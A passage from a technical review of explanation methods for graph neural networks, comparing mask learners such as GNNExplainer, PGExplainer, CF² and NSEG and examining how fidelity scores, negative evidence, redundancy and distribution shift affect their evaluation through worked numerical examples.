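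Luo and colleagues propose such joint training to make GNNs more accurate on noisy graphs. They first train the classifier alone, then update both networks to reduce the classifier's errors on full graphs and on sampled explanations. Neither part of this loss rules out a code in any self-explainable network trained this way, since a flexible classifier can learn to handle both full graphs and coded explanations. Their networks do not seem to have relied on a code in tests on three synthetic datasets, where the explanations matched the planted patterns at least as well as those of the ordinary PGExplainer.

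A frozen classifier makes codes harder to use but does not rule them out. A small fragment may be so unlike the training graphs that the classifier assigns it the right class by accident.

### Several local explainers in place of one

*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* raises a second objection, to PGExplainer's actual design. PGExplainer scores an edge from the representations of nearby nodes, so it cannot use anything beyond the reach of the GNN's layers. This is a problem when several patterns can each produce the same label.

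Suppose NO₂ and NH₂ each occur in 80% of molecules, independently of each other, and either one is enough to make a molecule mutagenic. Each group has two bonds, and explanations may contain two bonds on average. An explainer that uses the whole molecule can return NO₂ if it is present and NH₂ otherwise, which takes 1.92 bonds on average. A local explainer cannot decide whether to keep one group based on whether the other is present. Keeping every group would take 3.2 bonds on average, so it has to lower the probability of keeping each bond to 0.625. Bonds are sampled independently, so both bonds of a group are kept only 39% of the time.

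The paper only outlines its general proof, which also relies on the size limit. For patterns of equal size, the proof works only if their frequencies add up to more than 1. If each group occurred in 30% of molecules, a local explainer could keep all of them and use about 1.2 bonds on average.

Choosing one group would not be an improvement by GraphMask's standard. If the network used both groups, returning only NO₂ is the same kind of shortcut as returning one edge of a star. GraphMask withholds an overview from the explainer to prevent such choices, whereas the factorized method provides one to allow them. Users need the overview if they want a short sufficient reason, but are better off without it if they want everything the network relied on.

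The factorized method, K-FactExplainer, trains k scoring networks like PGExplainer's, plus one more that takes the representations of the whole graph as input and assigns each of the k a weight. An edge's probability is the weighted average of its k scores. In the example, one scorer could specialise in NO₂ and another in NH₂. The weights would have to strongly favour one scorer, because the method still samples edges independently. With equal weights, all four bonds would have a probability of 0.5, and the sample would often mix pieces of both groups.

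The method chooses k by first running an ordinary PGExplainer and counting how many neighbourhoods are needed to cover the nodes in each explanation. It uses the largest count as its estimate of k, so a poor first explainer can distort the estimate.

The most direct test used 1,000 synthetic graphs in which each class had two possible patterns. It measured the share of a pattern's edges among the top-ranked edges, for whichever pattern the explainer covered best. PGExplainer scored 0.433, and K-FactExplainer scored 0.442 with one scorer, 0.615 with two and 0.712 with three. On Mutagenicity, using 60 scorers raised the time per explanation only from 2.5 to 5.8 milliseconds.

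K-FactExplainer also did better on some datasets with only one pattern per class, where locality should not matter. The paper attributes this to information that the GNN loses when it combines messages. As evidence, it reports AUC, the probability that an edge from the pattern ranks above one outside it, on BA-Community. Going from 1 to 60 scorers raised AUC from 0.850 to 0.952 when the GNN's representations had 20 numbers, but only from 0.893 to 0.897 when they had 80. But if lost information were the whole problem, the wider GNN should have reached at least 0.952. The results for BA-2motifs are also inconsistent, with an AUC of 0.821 in the main comparison but no more than 0.588 in the paper's breakdown for 1 to 60 scorers. The evidence for extra scorers is therefore strongest where a class has several patterns.

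## What a high-scoring mask can leave out

A mask with the lowest possible loss can still be a misleading explanation of a prediction, because the loss depends only on the network's output for the masked graph. Neither longer training nor a shared explainer that minimises the same loss can correct this.

### Evidence against the predicted class

In the four-neighbour example, the mask with the lowest cross-entropy keeps a and b and drops c. The size penalty removes d as well. The network then gives "+" a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.881 on the full graph. There, c cancelled 4 of the 6 points that a and b contributed, and losing either a or b would have reversed the prediction. Someone who sees only the mask would instead conclude that two neighbours made the prediction almost certain. The mask also gives c the same value as d, which had no influence.

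He, Rafiey and colleagues explain this behaviour with two propositions about GNNExplainer. The first is the one-layer result described earlier, in which the best explanation keeps exactly the edges with positive contributions. The second allows more layers but considers one edge at a time. It concerns a binary classifier that predicts "+" with score z, and an edge with mask value m:

- If ∂z/∂m > 0 for every m from 0 to 1, the best mask value is 1.
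- If ∂z/∂m < 0 for every m from 0 to 1, the best mask value is 0.

The loss is −ln σ(z), which falls whenever the score z rises, so the best mask value depends on the sign of the gradient, not its size. Without a size penalty, an edge that adds 0.1 to the score ends with a mask value of 1, just like an edge that adds 3. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may be why plain edge gradients beat GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

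An edge with no influence has a gradient of 0, so only the penalties move its mask value. If the size penalty lowers that value to 0, the edge can't be distinguished from negative evidence, a problem that Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer observed in 2021. Mask values run from 0 to 1, so no objective could make them show a negative contribution. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) also reports that the direction of an edge's effect remains unclear, but attributes this to mutual information, which can only be positive, rather than to the mask's range.

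The difference between c and d matters to anyone who acts on the scores. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) uses edge scores to choose which edges to prune, and notes that some explanation methods give negative scores. Pruning d would not change the prediction, while pruning c would raise the probability of "+" from 0.881 to 0.998.

Comparing the network's output on the explanation with its output on the full graph can reveal the omission. In the example, the score rises from 2 on the full graph to 6 on the explanation, and the difference of 4 is the amount c subtracted. In a nonlinear network, a rise in the predicted probability suggests missing negative evidence but does not prove it, since distribution shift can have the same effect.

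### Testing the link with gradients

He, Rafiey and colleagues tested the propositions on a task designed by Faber and colleagues. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which ten are red, ten are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer linear network learned to tell without errors whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The team compared GNNExplainer's masks with those from a simple rule, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient exceeds a small threshold and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means that two masks are proportional and 0 means that they have no edges in common.

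Training a second mask on the opposite class recovers the negative evidence. In the four-neighbour example, a mask trained to explain "+" approaches (1, 1, 0, 0), and one trained to explain "−" approaches (0, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 1, −1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.990 with the true contributions, (3, 3, −4, 0), compared with 0.728 for the first mask alone. On the red and blue task, the same subtraction reached an average similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. However, the method requires a second optimisation and shows only the sign of each contribution, while a single gradient pass shows both sign and size.

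With more than two classes, the choice of which output to differentiate also matters. He, Rafiey and colleagues added green nodes to the task and found that the gradients of the predicted class's score no longer marked the other colours as negative. The network can score each colour separately, so a blue neighbour lowers the probability of red but need not lower its score. Suppose a node has three red neighbours, two blue and one green, and its class scores are 3, 2 and 1. The gradient of the red score for a blue edge is 0, but the gradient of ln P(red) is −0.245. Anyone looking for negative evidence in a multiclass network should therefore differentiate the log-probability or the difference between two class scores.

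The infection task described earlier was a harder test, with a four-layer nonlinear network and six classes. The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.847. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a completely flat mask has a similarity of 0.707 with a rule that keeps half the edges, and 0.837 with one that keeps 70%. GNNExplainer's masks were probably quite flat in this test, because 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003 would leave most mask values between about 0.43 and 0.57. The comparison's random and all-ones baselines are a better reference point than a similarity of 0.

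### When the gradient rule fails

The second proposition applies only when the gradient keeps its sign at every mask value. To see how often this happens, He, Rafiey and colleagues lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, using networks with one to five layers and eight real datasets. Only a small percentage of gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. The proposition therefore rarely applies to explanations of molecules, one of the main uses of these methods.

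Even in a linear network, the gradient of the score with respect to an edge's mask value m can change sign as m changes. Suppose one message crosses the edge once and contributes −4m to the score, while another crosses it in both directions and contributes 3m². At m = 1, the edge contributes −1 in total but the gradient is +2, so Positive Gradients keeps an edge that lowers the score. At m = 0.5, where GNNExplainer starts, the gradient is −1, so training correctly lowers the mask value.

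GNNExplainer nevertheless resembled Positive Gradients on real graph-classification data. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer's penalties, which push masks towards 0 or 1, may lead it to keep edges with a positive gradient at full weight and discard the others. They did not test this explanation separately.

Considering edges one at a time can also give the wrong answer when every sign is constant. Suppose v's other neighbours contribute +4, and its neighbour p passes on +3 from q and −5 from r. With masks on the edge from p to v and the edge from r to p, the score is

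z = 4 + m(p)·(3 − 5·m(r))

which is 2 on the full graph. While the edge from r is present, the gradient for the edge from p is always −2. While the edge from p is present, the gradient for the edge from r is always −5. The second proposition therefore assigns 0 to each edge separately, and deleting both gives a score of 4. But deleting only the edge from r gives 7. GNNExplainer adjusts both edges together, so it can find this better solution. He, Rafiey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may miss such dependencies.

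### Redundant evidence

An input graph may contain more evidence than a network needs for its prediction. *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions 1,3-dinitrobenzene, a mutagenic molecule with two nitro groups. Suppose a network gives a score of 3 if a molecule contains at least one nitro group and −3 otherwise, so the probability of "mutagenic" is 0.953 with a nitro group and 0.047 without one. The prediction then stays the same whether we keep only one of the two groups or remove just one from the full molecule.

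The table compares this network with one that needs two different groups to be present together. The last column is the probability with the explanation alone minus the probability without the explanation.

| What the network requires | Explanation | Probability from the explanation alone | Probability without the explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either group | one group | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |
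| either group | both groups | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.905 |
| both groups | one group | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 |
| both groups | both groups | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.905 |

If either group is enough for the prediction, the smallest sufficient explanation contains only one group, while the smallest necessary explanation contains both. If the network needs both groups, the smallest sufficient explanation contains both, and the smallest necessary explanation leaves one out. Neither requirement is therefore more complete in general, and a user who doesn't know how the network combines its evidence can't tell in advance which explanation will omit something.

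A soft mask makes the choice between redundant groups even more arbitrary. If each nitro group has a single mask value and the score is 6·min(1, m₁ + m₂) − 3, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all score 3 and have the same size penalty. The entropy penalty favours the first two, and the random starting values determine which of them the optimiser reaches. Gradients and single-group occlusion would not help choose between the groups, because both give each group a score of 0 on the full graph.

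Redundancy can also occur within a single pattern. A common synthetic benchmark uses a "house", a square with a triangle on top, as the expected explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. An explainer that returns only the triangle may have found everything the network needs, but scoring it against the whole house would count the missing edges as errors.

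A network may also predict a class without any evidence in the graph. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that a network can learn to predict one class by default and switch to another only when it detects a particular pattern. The nitro-group network does this, since it gives "harmless" a probability of 0.953 even for an empty graph. It predicts "harmless" because there is no nitro group, which no selection of existing edges can show.

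Wu and colleagues argue that explanations are not unique, because several subgraphs of the same size can produce the correct prediction. Their method, MatchExplainer, looks for alternatives by comparing the graph with others that the network puts in the same class. For each comparison, it pairs nodes with similar representations and selects a subgraph of fixed size. It discards subgraphs that do not preserve the prediction and, from the rest, returns the one whose removal lowers the class probability most.

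Comparing candidates by how much their removal lowers the predicted probability does not help when a molecule has two interchangeable nitro groups and the size limit allows only one. Removing either group lowers the probability by 0, so the candidates tie, and reporting both would be more informative than choosing one. With any explainer, a user can also delete the first explanation and run the network again. If the prediction stays the same, the remaining graph contains more evidence, and explaining it separately may reveal the second group.

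### The same class for a different reason

A sufficient subgraph can also yield the right prediction from evidence that did not support that prediction in the full graph. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* gives an example from sentiment analysis, where nodes are words and edges are grammatical relations. A review labeled positive predicts that a film will win no Academy Awards but will "definitely win some hearts". One run of GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts", while another selected "win academy awards", which sounds like praise only because the negation is missing.

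This problem arises only when edges interact. In the four-neighbour example, each edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges are present, so removing c cannot change a's contribution. In the example with p, q and r, however, p's message to v is −2 on the full graph and +3 once the edge from r is removed. In the mask that scores 7, p therefore appears to support "+", although it counts against "+" on the full graph.

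The paper identifies two ways in which a subgraph can preserve a prediction without explaining it. The masked graph may differ so much from the training data that the network's output is unreliable, or it may contain different causes from those the network used on the full graph. Both should leave traces in the network's internal representations, so the proposed repair makes the explanation's representations resemble those of the full graph:

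loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ ‖h − h′‖²

Here h is a representation from the full graph, h′ is the corresponding one from the masked graph, and the sum covers the network's layers. For node classification, the comparison can use the nodes' representations, but after a pooling step it uses the average for the whole graph.

If the score serves as the representation in the four-neighbour example, the best explanation, meaning the one with the lowest loss, depends on λ, the weight on representation matching. When λ is below 0.003, the best explanation is a and b together. Between 0.003 and 0.078, it is a or b alone, with a score of 3. Above 0.078, it is a, b and c, which reproduces the full graph's score of 2. Representation matching can therefore restore negative evidence, but only if λ is high enough. A very high λ can also favour keeping irrelevant parts of the graph, because the full graph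 always matches itself perfectly.

Plain distance treats every dimension of a representation as equally important. A second version of the method therefore groups the representations of other graphs into about 20 clusters and describes each representation by its distances to the cluster centres, or anchors. The loss compares these distances. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) adds two alternatives. One describes a representation by its probabilities of belonging to different Gaussian clusters, and the other trains a neural network to estimate the mutual information between the two representations.

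*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* also offers a justification from information theory, but it does not hold up. The argument begins with the information that the full graph G, the explanation G′ and the prediction Y share, and expands it to

I(G′; Y) + I(G; G′) + H(G′ | G, Y) − H(G′)

The paper drops the last two terms because they are related to the explanation's size, leaving the usual objective plus a term that rewards resemblance to the full graph. But if an explainer makes no random choices, G determines G′, so H(G′ | G, Y) is 0 and I(G; G′) equals H(G′). The last three terms then cancel and only the usual objective remains, so the case for representation matching depends on experiments.

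The most revealing experiment used a deliberately biased network. Each graph in its dataset, MixMotif, consists of one of three patterns (a cycle, a house or a grid) attached to one of three base graphs (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the label is the pattern. One network was trained on data where patterns and base graphs were unrelated, and a second on data where each pattern tended to appear with a particular base graph. The second network was 99.4% accurate on similarly biased data but 76.5% accurate when the association was absent, so it had partly learned to recognise the base graph.

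A faithful explainer should give the pattern less importance for the second network than for the first. PGExplainer's AUC for the pattern's edges was 0.711 with the first network and 0.748 with the second, so its explanations did not reveal the bias. With anchor matching, the AUC fell from 0.795 with the first network to 0.266 with the second.

Representation matching clearly detected a difference that PGExplainer missed, but an AUC of 0.266 may exaggerate it. An AUC below 0.5 means the explainer usually ranked edges of the base graph above edges of the pattern. Yet a network that ignored the pattern would be right only about a third of the time on unbiased data with three classes, and this one was right 76.5% of the time, so it must still have relied on the pattern considerably. The paper treats a lower AUC as better for this network, but a faithful explanation would have included both the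 base graph and the pattern.

Matching also helped on datasets with known answers. For Mutagenicity, the anchor version raised PGExplainer's AUC from 0.837 to 0.945 and GNNExplainer's from 0.749 to 0.789. λ was chosen by grid search, and performance rose and then fell as λ increased. Someone explaining a network in use has no known answer to tune λ against, so it is sensible to try several values and check which edges remain.

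### Requiring necessity and sufficiency together

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called CF² that looks for the smallest explanation that is both sufficient and necessary. The paper illustrates the need for both conditions with a molecule that is mutagenic because of its nitrobenzene structure, a carbon ring with a nitro group. A search for a sufficient explanation returned this structure plus edges from other rings, while a search for a necessary one returned only three edges, whose removal is enough to break the structure. Extra edges are a risk mainly when the size penalty is weak, since sufficiency alone gives no reason to remove harmless edges.

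In the notation of Cai and colleagues, CF² minimises the explanation's size subject to

α · P(class | explanation) − (1 − α) · P(class | rest of the graph) > λ

where λ is now the required strength. This solves the problem of the two nitro groups if the threshold is high enough. Cai and colleagues ran CF² with α = 0.6. At that setting, one of two interchangeable groups has a strength of 0.191 and both together have 0.553. A threshold of 0.1 would accept one group, while a threshold of 0.3 would require both. If the network needs both groups, one alone has a strength of only 0.009, so either threshold would select the pair.

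NSEG, Cai and colleagues' method, needs no weight α because it maximises the guaranteed minimum described earlier for the probability that an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. The true probability can be higher, and could be as high as 0.8 in the earlier example with a minimum of 0.7. The minimum equals the true probability under monotonicity, a condition that rules out cases where the class would change with the explanation but stay the same without it.

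NSEG also defines "without the explanation" more broadly than CF². Because the explanation can be absent in many ways, NSEG averages over random alternatives instead of testing only the rest of the graph. When it explains edges and node features together, it considers alternatives with different edges, different features, or both. In one molecule, the explanation alone gave "mutagenic" a probability of 0.93, and an example of each kind of alternative gave 0.44, 0.41 and 0.38. These three values average 0.41, so they would give a guaranteed minimum of 0.93 − 0.41 = 0.52.

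These methods require more computation than GNNExplainer, which runs the network once per training step. CF² runs it twice, once on the explanation and once on the rest. NSEG runs it at least four times per step for edges and features together, and more if it draws several samples of each kind.

In tests by Cai and colleagues, the benefit varied widely between datasets. On Mutagenicity, after rounding mask values to 0 or 1, removing NSEG's explanation changed 97.9% of predictions, and keeping only the explanation changed 0.8%. For CF², the figures were 96.6% and 0.8%, so NSEG's extra sampling made little difference. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset, the figures were 99.1% and 0% for NSEG, compared with 55.2% and 56.3% for CF². On MSRC_21, a dataset built from segmented images, GNNExplainer optimises only sufficiency but still scored 92.6% on a combined measure of both requirements, compared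 with 78.8% for NSEG. The tests also somewhat favour NSEG, because they measure almost exactly what it optimises.

Rounding the mask can undo much of the gain. On Tree-Cycles, another synthetic dataset, removing NSEG's soft explanation of edges and features changed every prediction. Removing the explanation obtained with a threshold of 0.5 changed only 21.6% of them.

Requiring both sufficiency and necessity does not restore negative evidence. In the four-neighbour example, a and b together score 0.980 on NSEG's objective, compared with 0.684 for a alone and 0.381 for a, b and c. Adding c makes the explanation less sufficient because it lowers the probability of "+" from 0.998 to 0.881. It also makes the explanation less necessary, because removing c along with a and b leaves a graph that gives "+" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.018. No choice of α in CF² would therefore favour including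 c. If the user needs to know what counted against a prediction, edge gradients or a second mask for the opposite class would show it more directly.

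## Testing faithfulness by removing edges

CF² and NSEG build sufficiency and necessity into the search for an explanation. Researchers more often measure the two qualities afterwards, with a pair of scores, fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus. Neither score requires a known correct explanation, so both work on real data, and researchers still use them to evaluate new methods. Feng and colleagues, for example, used fidelity tests in 2026 to compare APEX with other explainers.

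### The two scores

The test of a single prediction has four steps:

1. Run the network on the full graph G and record the probability of the class y.
2. Reduce the mask to an explanation subgraph S, for example the k edges with the highest values.
3. Delete the edges of S from the graph and run the network on the rest.
4. Run the network on S alone.

The scores are the two drops in probability, usually averaged over many predictions:

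fidelity-plus = P(y | G) − P(y | G without S)

fidelity-minus = P(y | G) − P(y | S)

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls an explanation more necessary when its fidelity-plus is higher and more sufficient when its fidelity-minus is lower. A second, label-based version of the scores replaces each probability with 1 if the network predicts y and 0 otherwise, so it records only changes in the predicted class.

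In the four-neighbour example, the model gives "+" a probability of 0.881 on the full graph. Deleting a and b leaves a score of −4 and a probability of 0.018, so fidelity-plus is 0.863. Keeping only a and b gives a probability of 0.998, so fidelity-minus is −0.117. The table also covers three other explanations.

| Explanation | Fidelity-plus, probability | Fidelity-minus, probability | Fidelity-plus, label | Fidelity-minus, label |
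|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.863 | −0.117 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0.612 | −0.072 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 0.381 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | −0.117 | 0.863 | 0 | 1 |

The label version gives the first three explanations the same perfect score, although they contain different evidence. The probability version gives them different scores, but those scores depend on the shape of the sigmoid. Measured on probabilities, a alone has 71% of the fidelity-plus of a and b together, but it has only half when measured on the network's raw score, where the drops are 3 and 6.

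As in GNNExplainer's loss, the choice of y matters when the network is wrong. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the true label as y, whereas Di Mauro and colleagues use the class that the network predicted on the intact graph. Suppose an explanation identifies the bonds that led a network to misclassify a molecule, and deleting them corrects the mistake. Fidelity-plus is then 1 if y is the predicted class, but 0 − 1 = −1 if y is the true label, which lowers the average even though the explanation is good.

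An explanation can include irrelevant edges without scoring worse. For example, adding d to the explanation of a and b leaves both scores unchanged. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove more generally that fidelity-plus does not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. Comparisons therefore usually fix the sparsity, the share of edges that the explanation leaves out. At 50% sparsity, every explanation of the four-neighbour prediction has two edges.

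Testing several deletion sizes avoids having to choose one. Di Mauro and colleagues delete the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and take the area under the curve of output changes. With the signed ranking a, b, d, c, deleting a lowers the probability by 0.612, and deleting both a and b lowers it by 0.863. The area up to 50%, with straight lines between the points, is 0.261. If an explainer instead ranks edges by the size of their influence regardless of sign, c comes first. Deleting c raises the probability by 0.117, and deleting both c and a raises it by 0.072. Increases count as negative, so the area is −0.038. The second ranking correctly identifies the edge with the largest influence, but it scores worse than no explanation.

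The names Fidelity+ and Fidelity− do not always refer to the same procedures. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Fidelity+ starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring elements first, so it is closer to a test of sufficiency. Fidelity− deletes edges in order of importance.

### What a negative fidelity-minus means

A fidelity-minus of −0.117 means that the network assigns "+" a probability 0.117 higher on the explanation than on the full graph. In the example, this happens because the explanation omits the negative evidence from c. The explanation containing a, b and c has a fidelity-minus of exactly 0 because it reproduces the network's original confidence. If lower is better, it still ranks below the explanation containing only a and b, and even below the one containing only a.

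As with NSEG, combining the two requirements does not remove this preference. The characterization score in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* is the harmonic mean of fidelity-plus and 1 − fidelity-minus. It is 0.974 for a and b together, 0.779 for a alone, and 0.552 for a, b and c together. When fidelity-minus is negative, the second term exceeds 1, so an explanation scores higher for exaggerating the prediction.

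Azzolin et al. and Amara et al. define fidelity with absolute values, which reverses the ranking by sufficiency. The distance from the original probability is then 0.117 for a and b together, 0.072 for a alone, and 0 for a, b and c together. But the absolute version of fidelity-plus gives c a score of 0.117, as if c had supported the prediction. Signed values can cancel when averaged, since +0.3 on one graph and −0.3 on another average to 0. Reporting the signed value for each prediction avoids both problems.

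When fidelity-minus compares labels and y is the predicted class, it cannot be negative, because its first term is always 1. It is negative if y is the true label and the network misclassifies the full graph but classifies the explanation correctly.

### Testing what the explainer optimised

For a hard mask, GNNExplainer's cross-entropy and fidelity-minus contain the same information about one prediction. Since CE = −ln P(y | S),

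fidelity-minus = P(y | G) − e^(−CE)

The first term does not depend on the explanation, so among explanations of equal size, the one with the lowest cross-entropy always has the lowest fidelity-minus. For a alone, the cross-entropy of 0.049 gives a fidelity-minus of 0.881 − 0.952, or about −0.07.

The training objective and the test do not match exactly in practice. GNNExplainer trains a soft mask with penalties, while the test uses the subgraph left after thresholding. PGExplainer's original loss also targets the network's full set of probabilities, so it does not reward exaggeration in the same way. Still, if a mask learner beats edge gradients on fidelity-minus, the result mainly shows that it optimised its objective well, much as a low training loss would.

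GraphMask's experiment with coloured stars shows how little passing a label-based test of sufficiency can establish. Single edges that preserved the network's answer would have passed, although they were only a small part of what the network had counted. Testing PGExplainer on new graphs checks whether its scoring network generalises, but the criterion remains the same. Fidelity-plus is a more independent test of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but less so of CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and NSEG, which optimise the effect of removing edges.

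### Distribution shift

Both the loss and the fidelity scores are valid only if the network's output on a masked graph is meaningful. But a network learns from complete graphs, and its behaviour on fragments may be arbitrary. A nitro group, for instance, has three atoms joined by two bonds, while the molecules in the MUTAG dataset used by Amara and colleagues have 30 atoms on average. This difference between masked graphs and training graphs is called distribution shift.

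Suppose a network recognises nitro groups but was not trained on small molecules, and classifies anything with fewer than ten bonds as harmless. It therefore classifies the nitro group alone as harmless. The group's label-based fidelity-minus is 1, the worst possible value, although the group is the reason for the original prediction. Deleting eight carbon-skeleton bonds from a mutagenic molecule with 17 bonds leaves nine, so the prediction changes to "harmless". The eight bonds get a perfect fidelity-plus of 1, although the network used them only as a sign that the molecule was of normal size.

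Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, construct a similar case with a cycle hidden in a random graph. The classifier requires the cycle and a minimum number of edges. The cycle alone has too few edges, so fidelity-minus equals fidelity-plus even though the explanation is correct.

Measurements on trained networks suggest that the shift is common. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) compared the network's representation of each full graph with its representation of the known correct explanation. The average cosine similarity was 0.579 on BA-2motifs, 0.775 on MUTAG and 0.962 on Tree-Cycles, so the size of the shift varied greatly between datasets. Amara and colleagues found that the network's representations of fragments from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those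 of toxic ones, and that the network classified them as non-toxic.

Zheng and colleagues examined a molecule for which a deliberately wrong explanation scored better than the annotated one. The wrong explanation, ten edge changes away, had a higher fidelity-plus (0.697 against 0.619) and a lower fidelity-minus (−0.030 against 0.627), both of which are meant to indicate a better explanation. Distribution shift is a plausible cause, but not the only one. The network was 81% accurate on the test molecules, and it may have relied on something other than the annotated group. If so, the fidelity scores would be right about the network, and the error would be in the annotation.

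The shift affects the explainer's training as well as the test. An optimiser that maximises class probability can select a strange fragment that the network happens to classify with confidence. It can also reject the correct fragment because the network misclassifies it. A fidelity test that shares this error will give the explainer's choice a good score, so a good score does not rule the error out.

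### Blending the explanation into another graph

MixupExplainer changes the objective so that the network sees something closer to a complete graph. At each training step it draws a second graph b at random from the dataset and obtains a mask for it from the same explainer. It then joins the explanation of the original graph a to what remains of b. The edge weights in the blended graph are

λ · m(e) for the edges of a

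1 − λ · m(e) for the edges of b

With λ = 1, an edge of b with a mask value of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 in the blend, and one with a mask value of 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. The two graphs keep separate nodes, and a few random edges connect them. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed on the network's prediction for the blended graph. If a is mutagenic because of a nitro group, the explainer should learn that attaching this group to the skeleton of another molecule makes the result mutagenic too.

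Zhang and colleagues added this blending step to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer and measured AUC against known explanations on six datasets. On BA-2motifs, it raised the average AUC over ten runs from 0.660 to 0.869 for GNNExplainer and from 0.679 to 0.920 for PGExplainer. The gains on MUTAG were smaller, from 0.539 to 0.612 for GNNExplainer and from 0.843 to 0.871 for PGExplainer. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer's AUC rose from 0.379 to 0.501, which is no better than chance.

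Other results are consistent with distribution shift as the cause. On BA-2motifs, the blended graphs had a cosine similarity of 0.901 with the originals, compared with 0.579 for explanations alone. On Tree-Cycles, where the shift was already small, blending lowered the similarity from 0.962 to 0.953 and raised GNNExplainer's AUC by only 0.007. Across the datasets, larger gains in similarity were associated with larger gains in AUC. Zhang and colleagues left fidelity out of their evaluation because distribution shift affects it too.

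The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. It requires that the remainder of b add no information about the label of a, and drawing b at random ensures this. But the remainder can still affect the network's prediction, because if the explainer has not yet found the important part of b, the blend also contains evidence for the class of b. Zhang and colleagues prove that blending brings explanations closer to the original distribution, but the proof assumes that the explainer has already correctly separated the important part of each graph from the remainder.

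On BA-2motifs, the best setting was λ = 0.1, where no edge of a has a weight above 0.1 and every edge of b keeps a weight of at least 0.9, including the pattern that determines the class of b. The improvement there cannot come simply from replacing an irrelevant background. Blending beat the ordinary PGExplainer for every λ tested from 0.05 to 1, so the benefit did not depend on that setting. Zhang and colleagues chose λ by grid search, so users face the same tuning problem as with representation matching.

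The extra computing time for the blend grows linearly with the number of edges in the two graphs. The blend also requires a mask for b, which is quick to compute with a shared explainer but slower when each mask needs its own optimisation.

### Removing small random fractions

Zheng and colleagues proposed robust fidelity, which leaves the network and the explanation unchanged but removes fewer edges during the test. For fidelity-plus, it deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ instead of deleting them all. For fidelity-minus, it keeps the whole explanation and keeps each of the other edges with probability α₂. It then averages the change in output over 50 random samples.

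Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores. If α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes, which avoids distribution shift but makes the scores uninformative. Zheng and colleagues recommend α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, which leave every test graph close to the original.

In the four-neighbour example, this setting deletes exactly one of a and b 18% of the time and both 1% of the time. The exact average, which sampling approximates, is

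0.18 × 0.612 + 0.01 × 0.863 = 0.119

The explanation containing only a gets 0.1 × 0.612 = 0.061. For robust fidelity-minus, a and b together get −0.012, because the test occasionally deletes c. On the same measure, a alone gets +0.044, compared with −0.072 for ordinary fidelity-minus. The prediction depends on b while c is present, so occasionally deleting b lowers the average probability. Robust fidelity-minus therefore tests whether edges outside the explanation still matter in a nearly complete graph, not whether the explanation is enough on its own.

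To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues started with known explanations and made worse ones by deleting some correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good score should get steadily worse as errors increase, so fidelity-plus should have a rank correlation of −1 with the number of errors. With a GCN on MUTAG, ordinary fidelity-plus had a correlation of −0.190 and the robust version −1.000. On Tree-Cycles, the figures were 0.229 and −0.990.

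The method failed for a GIN on Tree-Grid, where both versions of fidelity-plus had a correlation of +1.000 and so consistently ranked worse explanations above better ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalised poorly on this dataset, but its test accuracy was 97%. Alternatively, it may not have used the grid pattern in the expected way. The whole experiment uses the planted pattern as the ground truth for what the network relies on, so it shows directly that robust fidelity agrees with annotations. It supports faithfulness only if the network does rely on the annotated edges.

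Small deletions are also a poor test of redundant evidence. In the earlier network, either of two nitro groups is enough to predict "mutagenic". If deleting either of a group's two bonds destroys the group, then with α₁ = 0.1 the test destroys a given group 19% of the time and both groups only 3.6% of the time. The correct explanation, which contains both groups, gets a robust fidelity-plus of only 0.033, although deleting it entirely lowers the probability by 0.905. If the network needed both groups, the same explanation would get 0.311. A low value can therefore mean either that the edges do not matter or that they are redundant.

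The fractions must also be chosen carefully. In the tests with a GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for fidelity-plus changed sign once α₁ exceeded 0.2. Robust fidelity needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the ordinary scores. It also does not solve the problem of size. Azzolin and colleagues extend their proof to the robust version of fidelity-plus, so the score still does not penalize irrelevant edges in the explanation.

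### Retraining the network on damaged graphs

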